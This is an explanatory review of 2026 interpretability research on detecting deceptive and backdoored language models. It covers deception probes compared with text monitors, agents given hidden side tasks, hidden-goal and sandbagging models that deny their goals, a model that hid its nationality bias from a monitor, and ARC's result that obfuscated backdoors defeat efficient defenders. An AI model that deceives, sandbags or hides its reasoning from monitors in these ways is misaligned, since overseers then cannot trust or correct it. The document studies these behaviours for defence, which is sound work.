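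Much apparent deception by models may be reflex. A stick insect fools predators without planning to, and a sleeper agent may have learned to write bad code whenever its prompt contains "2024". In another experiment, training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been deliberately hiding its reasons or following a learned habit without any awareness of why.

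A model may also be playing a role. One honesty test casts it as a secret service agent who has to reassure the president after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and calm expression. When the researchers asked it who had most likely written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If the model treats the scene as fiction, it may not be trying to deceive anyone.

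A prompt can even change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. Its claim to be Qwen looks like a lie, but it may be sincere. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports new evidence for a related concern, that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they are supposedly lying about, so a probe that fails to flag statements like these may be right.

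Some of these problems would remain even if we understood a network completely. Tracing the computation might settle whether the loan model had a plan or a habit. But Smith and colleagues point out that deception needn't have a mechanism of its own. A chess program can often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack, without a component for them, because its general search for good moves finds them. If a model's lies also come from general planning, there will be no deception circuit to find, and investigators will have to work out the plan's purpose in each case.

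### The strongest probes of 2026

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) chose an easier target in *Telling FIBS*. They studied *knowing falsehoods*, which are statements that a model believes are false, whatever its intentions. This excludes statements that are true but misleading. Knowing falsehoods are easier to label because the researchers could use conversations in which earlier text contradicts the falsehood. For example, an assistant gives a false answer and then replies "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately. They collected 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, half of them containing a falsehood.

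The researchers tested the resulting probes on AI agents doing computer tasks. Some agents also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks. The best text monitors, language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.976 and cost far more to run.

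The advantage was larger at a strict threshold. When 1% of innocent steps were wrongly flagged, the best probe on one large model caught 25–28 percentage points more of the hostile steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that false positives may still be a problem in realistic use. At a 1% rate, a company whose agents took 100,000 innocent steps a day would get 1,000 false alarms a day.

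The agents misbehaved because they were instructed to, and the text monitors had no access to the agents' system prompts. The probes might have had an unfair advantage if the activations retained traces of the instruction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found that its own probes detected whether a model had deceptive instructions rather than whether it had carried them out. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by counting an agent's steps before it began the side task as innocent, so a probe that detected only the instruction would have wrongly flagged those steps.

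Some of the best probes were nonlinear. When Kimi K3 was the agent, linear probes scored 0.89, while two designs that combine information from many layers and positions scored 0.98. One of these is a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. The simplest method arguably fell short here, but more data and a larger classifier made up the difference, and neither explains how the model decides to lie.

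The harder test used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective on seven of them. The new probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on two whose goals concerned gender, and 0.63 on one trained to underperform at maths. The researchers argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour into its context, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

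To get reliable labels, the researchers kept only lies that the model's written reasoning revealed, then hid that reasoning from the probe. The test therefore leaves out lies that a model never writes about, which are the most worrying kind. A much simpler method also did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the transformer probe. It used only the model's next-word probabilities to compare how likely the model was to admit the falsehood with how likely it was to deny it.

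In the eighth model, the probe worked only when the hidden goal was active. The model steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, and denied doing so, if its system prompt said that the user was a business customer, but behaved normally if the prompt said that the user was on the free tier. For business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials while flagging 2% of honest ones. For free users, it caught only 2% of the denials at the same rate of false alarms, which is no better than chance, perhaps because the model didn't "believe" in its goal when the goal was inactive. An auditor who tested only the free tier would have found nothing, but a complete explanation of the network would have included the mechanism for business customers.

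### What no efficient method can guarantee

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has a mathematical result about this. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study *backdoors*, changes to a function that alter its answer on a secret trigger and almost nowhere else. They define a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f*, which answers 0 or 1.
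2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\**, which differs from *f* on the trigger but on no more than a small fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender gets a complete description of the function, just as a reverse-engineer can read all of a network's weights. The defender can win only because the trigger is random. An attacker who knew the trigger before choosing *f* could start with a function that already had a backdoor there and produce *f\** by removing it. The defender might then have no way to tell *f* from *f\**.

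With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of allowed functions is, as measured by its *VC dimension*, *d*. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For rules of the form "answer 1 above some threshold", *d* is 1, because no threshold gives 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger. The defender's best possible probability of winning is 1 − Θ(*d*ε), or one half if that is greater, where Θ means "up to a constant factor", so the defender can win almost every time when ε is much smaller than 1/*d*.

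The defender's strategy is to learn a new function from examples of the given one, then check whether both give the same answer on the suspicious input. Suppose *d* is 100 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. The defender draws 200,000 random inputs, which have at most a 20% chance of including a changed one. If they include none, the examples all match the original function, and the learned function will almost always predict the original answer on the trigger. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. By the paper's bound, the defender wins about 99.85% of the time, given enough repetitions.

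The learning step in that proof takes exponential time, so it is too slow for large problems. But if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, a defender can use that algorithm instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

The result is the opposite for logic circuits whose size grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The original function uses a secret key to produce answers that look random. The attacker makes a version with a damaged key, which still gives the right answer on every input except the trigger, and writes in a wrong answer for the trigger. Then the attacker *obfuscates* the program, scrambling it so that no efficient test can distinguish it from another scrambled program with the same behaviour.

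The defender can't tell the original program from the backdoored one because, after scrambling, no efficient test can tell either from a third program, which has the damaged key and the right answer written in for the trigger. The third program behaves exactly like the original, so scrambling hides any difference between them. It differs from the backdoored program only in the answer written in for the trigger, and without the full key, that answer looks like a coin toss whether it is right or wrong.

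Large enough neural networks can imitate such circuits, so the theorem also limits reverse-engineering. A practical procedure that explained any network well enough to decide whether a given input was a trigger would be an efficient defender. The theorem rules out an efficient defender that works on every circuit, even one with access to every weight. An auditor who inspects a model before release has an even harder job, because nobody supplies a suspicious input. Christiano and colleagues chose the easier task of judging a given input partly because earlier work had shown that backdoors can be undetectable when no suspicious input is supplied.

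This rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that reverse-engineering will fail on trained networks. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, though a trained network could easily be obfuscated in a looser sense. Similarly, according to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the cryptographic barrier arises when an attacker chooses the function directly, but not when the attacker plants a backdoor through the labels of poisoned training data.

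### A case where reading the mechanism wins

Decision trees are a more encouraging example for reverse-engineering. A *decision tree* applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, that holds the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 20 tests deep receives about one input in a million, so a tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most about 0.1% of inputs to leaves at least that deep.

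Now suppose a backdoor changes less than one answer in a trillion. The trigger must reach a very deep leaf in either the original tree or the backdoored one, because shallow leaves would make the two trees disagree on too many inputs. The trigger is random, so it probably reaches a shallow leaf in the original tree and a deep one in the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore count the questions and reject any input that needs 20 or more.

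Christiano and colleagues call this a *mechanistic* defence because it uses how the function computes its answer. It is much faster than learning a new tree, and it doesn't run the tree on any other input. It also requires only one number rather than a complete explanation of the tree.

The same idea fails on some slightly more complicated functions. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input, in which every gate sees every combination of its inputs at least one time in eight on random inputs. Checking each gate for rare combinations would therefore miss the backdoor. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes it, so a defender may need to find the right description of a function before studying its mechanism helps.

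In the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, Christiano and colleagues use backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves well in training and badly when it sees that training is over. They warn that the lessons apply only as far as the analogy holds. In the backdoor game, the backdoor has to work for a random trigger, while a deceptive model's cues would arise from its architecture and training data. Defences that learn a new function may not work against deceptive models, because the same kind of learning could produce the same deception again. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for a mechanistic defence that detects how a model concludes that it is in training, but have few examples of such defences.

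Unlike the defender in the game, developers can also inspect the whole training process, including the data. In the cryptographic construction, a defender with the undamaged key could find the trigger easily. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying games in which the defender learns more about how the function came about, to see whether that makes detection feasible.

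## Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

Someone who can't find the trigger for a hidden behaviour may still be able to estimate how often the behaviour would occur. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on research at ARC, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it made-up news articles from that year, but a capable model might notice an inconsistency, such as an implausible president. They could instead randomise the president's name and every other detail they are unsure of, hoping that a few articles convince the model. Convincing articles might be so rare that the testers never generate one, so they need a way to estimate the probability of the bad behaviour without seeing it happen.

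ARC calls this problem *low probability estimation*. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) define it as estimating the probability that *C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1, where *M* is a model, *x* is an input drawn from a distribution *D*, and *C* is a test that returns 1 for a bad output and 0 for any other. Tiny probabilities matter because a model may handle far more inputs in use than in training. An accidental or adversarial change in the inputs can also make a rare failure common.

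### Why sampling needs about 1/p runs

Random sampling is the simple baseline, but it needs on the order of 1/*p* runs to observe a failure that has probability *p*. The chance that *N* independent runs all miss the failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to e^(−*Np*) when *p* is small. For a one-in-a-million failure, there is a 37% chance that a million runs all miss it, and still a 5% chance that three million do.

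Testers need many runs to measure the rate of a rare failure accurately. If each run fails with probability *p*, the number of failures in *N* runs averages *Np* and typically varies by about √(*Np*), so the relative error is about 1/√(*Np*). Getting within 10% for a one-in-a-million failure takes around 100 million runs. Testers who see no failures can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that *p* is below about 3/*N*. Even a billion runs without a failure are compatible with a rate of three per billion, or three failures a day for a service that answers a billion requests a day.

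### Three conditions, each one in a million

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowing a network's structure could help. Suppose researchers find that a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold at once. If each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of all three is 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18. Seeing one catastrophe by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Researchers who know the structure can instead estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results. That takes about 3 million runs, or fewer if they also understand what produces each condition.

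A million runs per condition gives only a rough estimate. With 100 million runs per condition, the error would be about 10% for each condition's probability and 17% for the product, and the total number of runs would still be far below 10^18.

The larger risk is that the conditions aren't independent. Suppose an unnoticed component sets off all three together on one input in 10^12. The true probability is then about 10^−12, a million times the estimate, and 3 million runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake. The estimate is reliable only if nothing else connects the conditions, and checking that requires knowledge of the rest of the network. This is the clearest practical reason in the debate for wanting a complete explanation.

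### The matching sampling principle

ARC has turned the hope behind this example into a conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*. Under this principle, every network has a reasonably short explanation, and an algorithm given that explanation could estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does in the same time. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, researchers treat the network and the catastrophe test as one function that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so the function's average output is that probability.

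In symbols, write *M*_θ for a network with architecture *M* and weights θ. ARC's first version of the principle says that every architecture has an estimator *G*, and every θ has an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. *G* runs in time O(Time(*M*_θ) / ε²).
2. (*G*(θ, π, ε) − E_x[*M*_θ(*x*)])² ≤ ε² Var_x[*M*_θ(*x*)].
3. *G* is mechanistic.

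Here E_x is the average over random inputs, and Var_x is the variance, the average squared distance from that average. The quantity 1/ε² corresponds to the number of samples. If ε is 0.01, *G* may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network. The average of 10,000 samples has an expected squared error of 1/10,000 of the variance, which is the bound in condition 2.

This version has a loophole, because π could simply state the network's average output and *G* could copy it. ARC closes the loophole by giving the network another input, a context *c*, and choosing *c* at random. The estimator now has to give the average over *x* for whichever *c* it receives, and condition 2 becomes

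E_c[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)]].

If *c* is 100 bits long, there are 2^100 possible questions, far too many for the explanation to list the answers.

The principle depends on the word "mechanistic", which has no formal definition. Without condition 3 the principle would be trivial, since ordinary sampling meets the other two conditions on average. Roughly, ARC calls an estimator mechanistic if it deduces its answer from the network's structure, without treating the inputs it has checked as typical. Suppose an explanation suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs that the estimator checks. A sampler would estimate 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator would estimate 100/2^*n*, where 2^*n* is the number of possible inputs, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs to the rest. ARC believes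 that if the network does always output 1, a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator may answer 1 only once it has that explanation.

The argument for the principle is that a large departure from what a simple analysis predicts must have a reason. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits of input and outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, while a simple analysis suggests 50%. A sampler can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. The reason might be that only ten of the bits affect the output, which is 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation would identify those ten bits, and the estimator would then check the combinations one by one. With time for half of them, it would do slightly better than sampling, which is why ARC's general claim is only that an estimator can match sampling. ARC expects that an estimator that always does at least as well as sampling would do much better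 on trained networks, because they have much more structure. This is plausible, but the principle doesn't imply it.

### Explanations that nobody can read

ARC imagines each of these explanations as a text in a formal language, which an algorithm would read to produce the estimate. The text could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, and ARC doesn't expect people to understand it. ARC contrasts this "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that almost all other interpretability research aims for.

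So ARC's programme is a case for complete understanding by algorithms, not by people. One objection to Gao's vision is that no person can hold all of a model's detail in their head, and ARC's programme avoids it. But it gives up some of what Gao wanted, since an engineer couldn't use an unreadable explanation to learn why a safety method works or when it might break.

Nobody could check such an explanation by reading it, either, and ARC doesn't require the estimator to verify it. In the version of the principle meant for practical use, an algorithm builds the explanation as the network trains, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. The guarantee is that the estimates are accurate on average over the randomness of training. This would be valuable, but Olah hopes for a stronger claim, that a model will never lie.

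Even an accurate estimate would be only as useful as the test used to identify catastrophic outputs. ARC suggests that developers could build this test from language models that investigate each output. It acknowledges that a smarter model might fool them, but treats that as a separate problem.

### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton had already compared estimation methods on real but very small language models, transformers with one, two and four layers. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used cases where the model gave its highest score to one particular *token*, a word or piece of a word. They drew inputs from eight simple distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, choosing each token independently.

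To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. They then selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and limited each method to 65,536 runs. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

The strongest methods used *importance sampling*, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model fails whenever its input contains a word that appears in one input in a million. Testers change the distribution so that the word appears in one input in ten, and they see about 100 failures in 1,000 runs. Because they made the word 100,000 times as common, they count each failure as 1/100,000 of a failure. That gives about 0.001 failures in 1,000 runs, or one in a million, which is the true rate.

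It is hard to know which inputs to favour. One of Wu and Hilton's methods raised the probability of each token separately, while the other searched for combinations of tokens and did better on the larger models. Both used gradients, which indicate how changing a token would affect the target's score. Gradients depend on the weights, so these methods aren't strictly black-box. Hilton calls them black-box because they work by finding inputs that produce the output, but he admits that the distinction is blurry.

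The main white-box method, *quadratic logit decomposition*, can make an estimate without finding such an input. It runs the model on ordinary inputs and splits each list of final activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real examples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of artificial examples that would produce the target token, and a sorting trick makes it possible to calculate this without checking each one.

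Both kinds of importance sampling beat this method, which clearly beat ordinary sampling. A simpler white-box method, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, was barely better than guessing a constant. The order was the same on the four distributions the researchers had held back until their methods were final. In October 2025, Hilton said that black-box methods were "in the lead".

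We can learn little about complete understanding from this comparison, because quadratic logit decomposition uses only the model's last layer and doesn't explain how the earlier layers work. The comparison does show that beating ordinary sampling isn't enough, since a stronger black-box method may do better.

Importance sampling must fail in some cases. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic *hash function* that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. But treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of 2^−256. A model that recognises the year 2032 might be a less extreme case of the same problem if testers can't write convincing articles.

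### Scoring the estimates

The ranking also depends on how researchers score mistakes. Wu and Hilton's main score for an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* was *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1, where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. Penalizing underestimates more heavily makes sense if missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. But the score is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities.

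In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would know those probabilities in a real application. They designed a family of scores that handle zeros and let the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. They also found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The earlier adjustment had made these zeros less damaging.

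Quadratic logit decomposition, by contrast, tends to overestimate the probability. Suppose, for example, that the two parts of the activations can only be (−1, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1), each equally often. The parts are uncorrelated but not independent, since the second is always the square of the first. Recombining them produces (0, 1) two times in nine, although the network never produces it. If only (0, 1) would lead to the target token, the method estimates the token's probability at 22% when it is actually zero.

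Parulekar and Liu's alternative breaks a rare event into stages. If one run in ten reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, one run in a million reaches the sixth. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target, copies them and varies the copies slightly. It then uses the activations that remain to estimate the chance of reaching the next stage. The variations follow a distribution fitted to the model's usual activations, so the estimate can be wrong if the fit is poor.

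When over- and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition could perform best because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling's lead is therefore less secure than it looked in 2024. The new method uses the model's internals, but it is still a form of sampling and doesn't explain how the model computes its outputs.

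### Passing distributions through a network

After these experiments, ARC turned to simpler networks where it could try to deduce the answer from all the weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied the *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a basic network in which each layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights and then applies a simple function to every result. They usually used *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights were random, as they are before training, and the inputs came from a bell curve. The task was to estimate one particular network's average output from its weights.

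Their method, *cumulant propagation*, never runs the network on an input. It starts with a description of the whole distribution of inputs and works out how each layer changes it. In one of the simplest versions, the description consists of an average for each neuron and a covariance for each pair, which measures how far the two vary together. Each layer takes three steps:

1. Multiply by the weights. If the averages are μ and the covariances are Σ, the new ones are *W*μ and *W*Σ*W*ᵀ, where *W* is the grid of weights and ᵀ swaps its rows and columns. This step is exact.
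2. Treat the value entering each neuron as a bell curve, and calculate its average and variance after ReLU.
3. Multiply the covariance of each pair of neurons by the probability that the first neuron's value is positive, and again by the same probability for the second. This is an approximation.

A small example shows where errors come from. Two neurons, *A* and *B*, receive independent values from a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. After ReLU, each has an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. A neuron in the next layer computes 2*A* − *B*, which has an average of 2 × 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.40 and a variance of 4 × 0.34 + 0.34 = 1.70. If that value followed a bell curve, its average after ReLU would be 0.74. The true average is 0.65. The estimate is wrong because a combination of only two neurons doesn't follow a bell curve closely.

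In a wide network, each neuron combines hundreds of others, so the bell curve fits much better. The method can correct for the remaining difference by tracking more *cumulants*, a series of statistics that begins with averages and covariances. The third and later cumulants are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. When the method tracks cumulants up to order *K*, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^*K*, where *n* is the network's width.

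Getting this to work took careful analysis. The covariance between two different neurons is usually small in a wide network, so a rough formula for it adds little error, but a neuron's own variance isn't small and needs an exact calculation. Without this and a related correction, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

### What the method saves

For a network of fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε², because each of the 1/ε² runs uses all *n*² weights in every layer. The best version of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to *n*/ε², which is faster by a factor of *n*. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and applies when the required error is small enough. It also ignores constant factors, so it doesn't show how wide a network has to be before cumulant propagation becomes faster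 than sampling.

Wu and colleagues tested that on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide. With two hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000, and with four by a factor of 10 to 100. With eight, they did worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The researchers conjecture that the squared error grows with the number of layers *L* as (*L*/*n*)^*K*, whereas sampling gets no less accurate in deeper networks. They measured compute in arithmetic operations, but on actual hardware their code was often slower than sampling, which Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to a lack of serious optimisation.

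The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. The researchers changed the last step of a four-layer network so that it output 1 when a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. With the same amount of compute as cumulant propagation, sampling could do 5,695 runs, so it was worse than always guessing zero for probabilities below about one in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, or roughly two in a million. It outperformed every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

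If such estimates are good enough, developers might eventually use them to train a model to avoid a disaster that never occurs among its training examples, which ordinary training can't do. As a demonstration, the researchers trained a small network to imitate another using only their estimates. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable as training makes a network less random.

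The main limitation is that the result covers only random networks. A random network hasn't learned anything, so it has no plan, trigger or circuit to explain, and the method relies on this. Training can make a few particular high-order cumulants important, and an estimator that tracks only the low-order ones would miss them. ARC suggests that researchers could use an explanation to identify which high-order cumulants to track, and update it after every training step. It compares the current result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step to be much harder. The inputs are also much simpler than language, and MLPs are simpler than the transformers used in language models.

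### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC opened the problem to outsiders in May 2026 through a contest run with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random MLP and predicts the average value of each neuron in the network's last layer. The program has a fixed budget of arithmetic operations, and its score depends mainly on the squared error of its predictions. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, though the organisers expected the best possible methods to be mechanistic.

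The networks in Phase 1 had 32 layers, up from eight in the warm-up round. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation compete.

ARC's conjecture about depth shows why the change matters. The table compares (*L*/*n*)³, the error predicted for third-order cumulants, to the error from using the whole budget on ordinary runs, counting two operations per weight for each run. Both are squared errors as a fraction of the variance, and the prediction leaves out an unknown constant.

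| Round | Width | Layers | Ordinary runs in the budget | Error from sampling | Predicted error, (*L*/*n*)³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | about 65,000 | 1/65,000 | 1/512 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | about 65,000 | 1/65,000 | 1/262,144 |

On these figures, sampling should win Phase 1 easily, while Phase 2 could go either way.

The Phase 1 entries support this. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) replaced random inputs with one evenly spread set used for every network. On the public test networks, this scored 4.2 times better than the ordinary sampling reference after adjusting for compute. Another entry, *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation*, used sampling for the first 31 layers and a formula based on the bell curve for the last. In *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant surveyed the methods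 and judged that passing distributions through all the layers was "closed as a competitor" at that depth.

When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on unseen networks to settle the final ranking. Phase 2 accepts submissions until 17 October 2026, and the winners will be announced on 15 November, according to a participant on the contest's forum. The Phase 1 outcome is a setback for cumulant propagation in deep networks. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is that some mechanistic method, not necessarily cumulant propagation, can match sampling.

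A win for cumulant propagation in Phase 2 would show that the method works on 16-layer networks, but those networks are still random. ARC has also assembled AlgZoo, a collection of very small trained networks, where an explanation has to account for something the network has learned.

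## Explaining very small networks completely

The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, have learned simple tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 *parameters*, the numbers set during training. ARC thinks researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding huge models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Because language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, ARC considers explaining these networks practically a prerequisite for fully explaining a language model.

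ARC accepts a description of what a network's neurons do as an explanation only if the description yields a mechanistic estimate of how often the network is right.

### Ten parameters

One of the simplest networks has two neurons. It reads two numbers, one at a time, and picks the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. On reading a number *x*, it changes the neurons' values from *h* to ReLU(*Wh* + *vx*). After the last number, it computes *Uh*, which gives a score for each position, and picks the position with the higher score. *v* has two parameters, *W* has four and *U* has four.

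ARC used its analysis of the trained network to build a perfect version by hand, with *v* = (1, −1), *W* = (−1, 1; 1, −1) and *U* = (1, −1; −1, 1), where semicolons separate rows. Suppose the numbers are 3 and then 1. After the first number, the neurons hold ReLU(3, −3) = (3, 0). After the second, they hold ReLU(−3 + 1, 3 − 1) = (0, 2). The scores are −2 for the first position and 2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the second position, which holds the smaller number. For any two numbers *x*₀ and *x*₁, the second score minus the first is 2(*x*₀ − *x*₁), which is positive exactly when the second number is smaller.

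The trained network is a less tidy version of this. The difference between its scores is *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive but change whenever a neuron switches on or off. These switches divide the plane of possible inputs into six wedges that meet at the origin. In four of them, the network is always right. The other two contain the line where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are equal, and the network can be right everywhere in them only if *a*₀ and *a*₁ are equal there. Training made *a*₀ and *a*₁ equal in those two wedges to within about one part in 2,048.

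The error rate follows from this small mismatch. Suppose *a*₀ is 1 + 1/2,048 and *a*₁ is 1. When *x*₀ is 1, the network makes a mistake if *x*₁ is between 1 and about 1.0005. In the plane of inputs, these mistakes fill two slivers on opposite sides of the origin, each about 1/4,096 of a radian wide. The inputs come from independent bell curves, so every direction from the origin is equally likely, and a full circle is 2π radians. The predicted error rate is therefore 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

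### Counting surprise

ARC uses *surprise accounting* to judge whether an explanation like this is complete. An event with a probability of one in 2^*k* carries *k* bits of surprise, so correctly guessing a coin toss carries one bit. ARC adds the surprise in the facts the explanation relies on to any surprise left in the network's accuracy once those facts are known.

| Fact | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
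| Whether each of the four weights in *W* is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| Near-equality of *a*₀ and *a*₁ in the other two wedges, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Accuracy, given all of the above | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no more than the bits of optimisation used to select it. For example, if only one in 2^40 random settings of the parameters worked this well, training would have supplied 40 bits, and the explanation would account for all of them. ARC thinks 40 is plausible because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. ARC doesn't calculate the number independently, so its claim of full understanding is partly a judgement.

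This standard prevents researchers from passing off an enormous list of facts as understanding. Checking six wedges one by one is fine, but the number of regions grows exponentially as a network takes more numbers as input, so the list would soon contain more bits than the parameters.

### From 32 parameters to 432

ARC's next network has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every region separately, and it estimated the network's accuracy roughly as efficiently as sampling does. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it was with the ten-parameter one. It also hand-built an improved version that is right 99.99% of the time.

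The network with 432 parameters has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC decoded five of its neurons, which it labels 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far, or zero if all have been negative. At each step, neuron 2 takes on the sum of their previous values, and neuron 4 takes on the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, if it does. With the numbers 3, 5 and 4, they would behave like this:

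| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest one. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the number read just before the latest, and neuron 1 ignores the one before that. This is useful because ignoring a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that computes a maximum of this kind for each of the ten positions and is right 99% of the time.

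That network shows how the task can be done, but it doesn't explain how the trained one works or why it fails 4.7% of the time, compared with 1% for the designed method. The designed network has 22 neurons and the trained one has only 16, so the trained one can't be an exact copy. Most of the 11 neurons that ARC hasn't decoded have dense connections, and ARC can't match them to parts of its own design. Its decodings of the other five are approximate, and the errors matter more for more complex neurons.

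ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to do this for most of the larger AlgZoo networks. Wu and colleagues beat sampling on much larger networks, but those networks had random weights.

The most detailed attempt in the comments came from Keane, who worked out which neurons are active at each step after the network reads its two largest numbers. Given that pattern, every remaining step is linear, so they can all be combined into a single matrix. But the matrix is different for each pair of positions that the two numbers can occupy. Keane wasn't sure that this answered what had been asked, and it still didn't deduce an estimate of the accuracy from the weights. At the end of August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still presented AlgZoo's networks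 as uninterpreted.

### Training networks to have simple circuits

A network with few parameters can be hard to explain because each parameter may serve several purposes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried making networks larger but removing most of the connections. They trained small language models on Python code, starting with dense networks. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually keeping fewer until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

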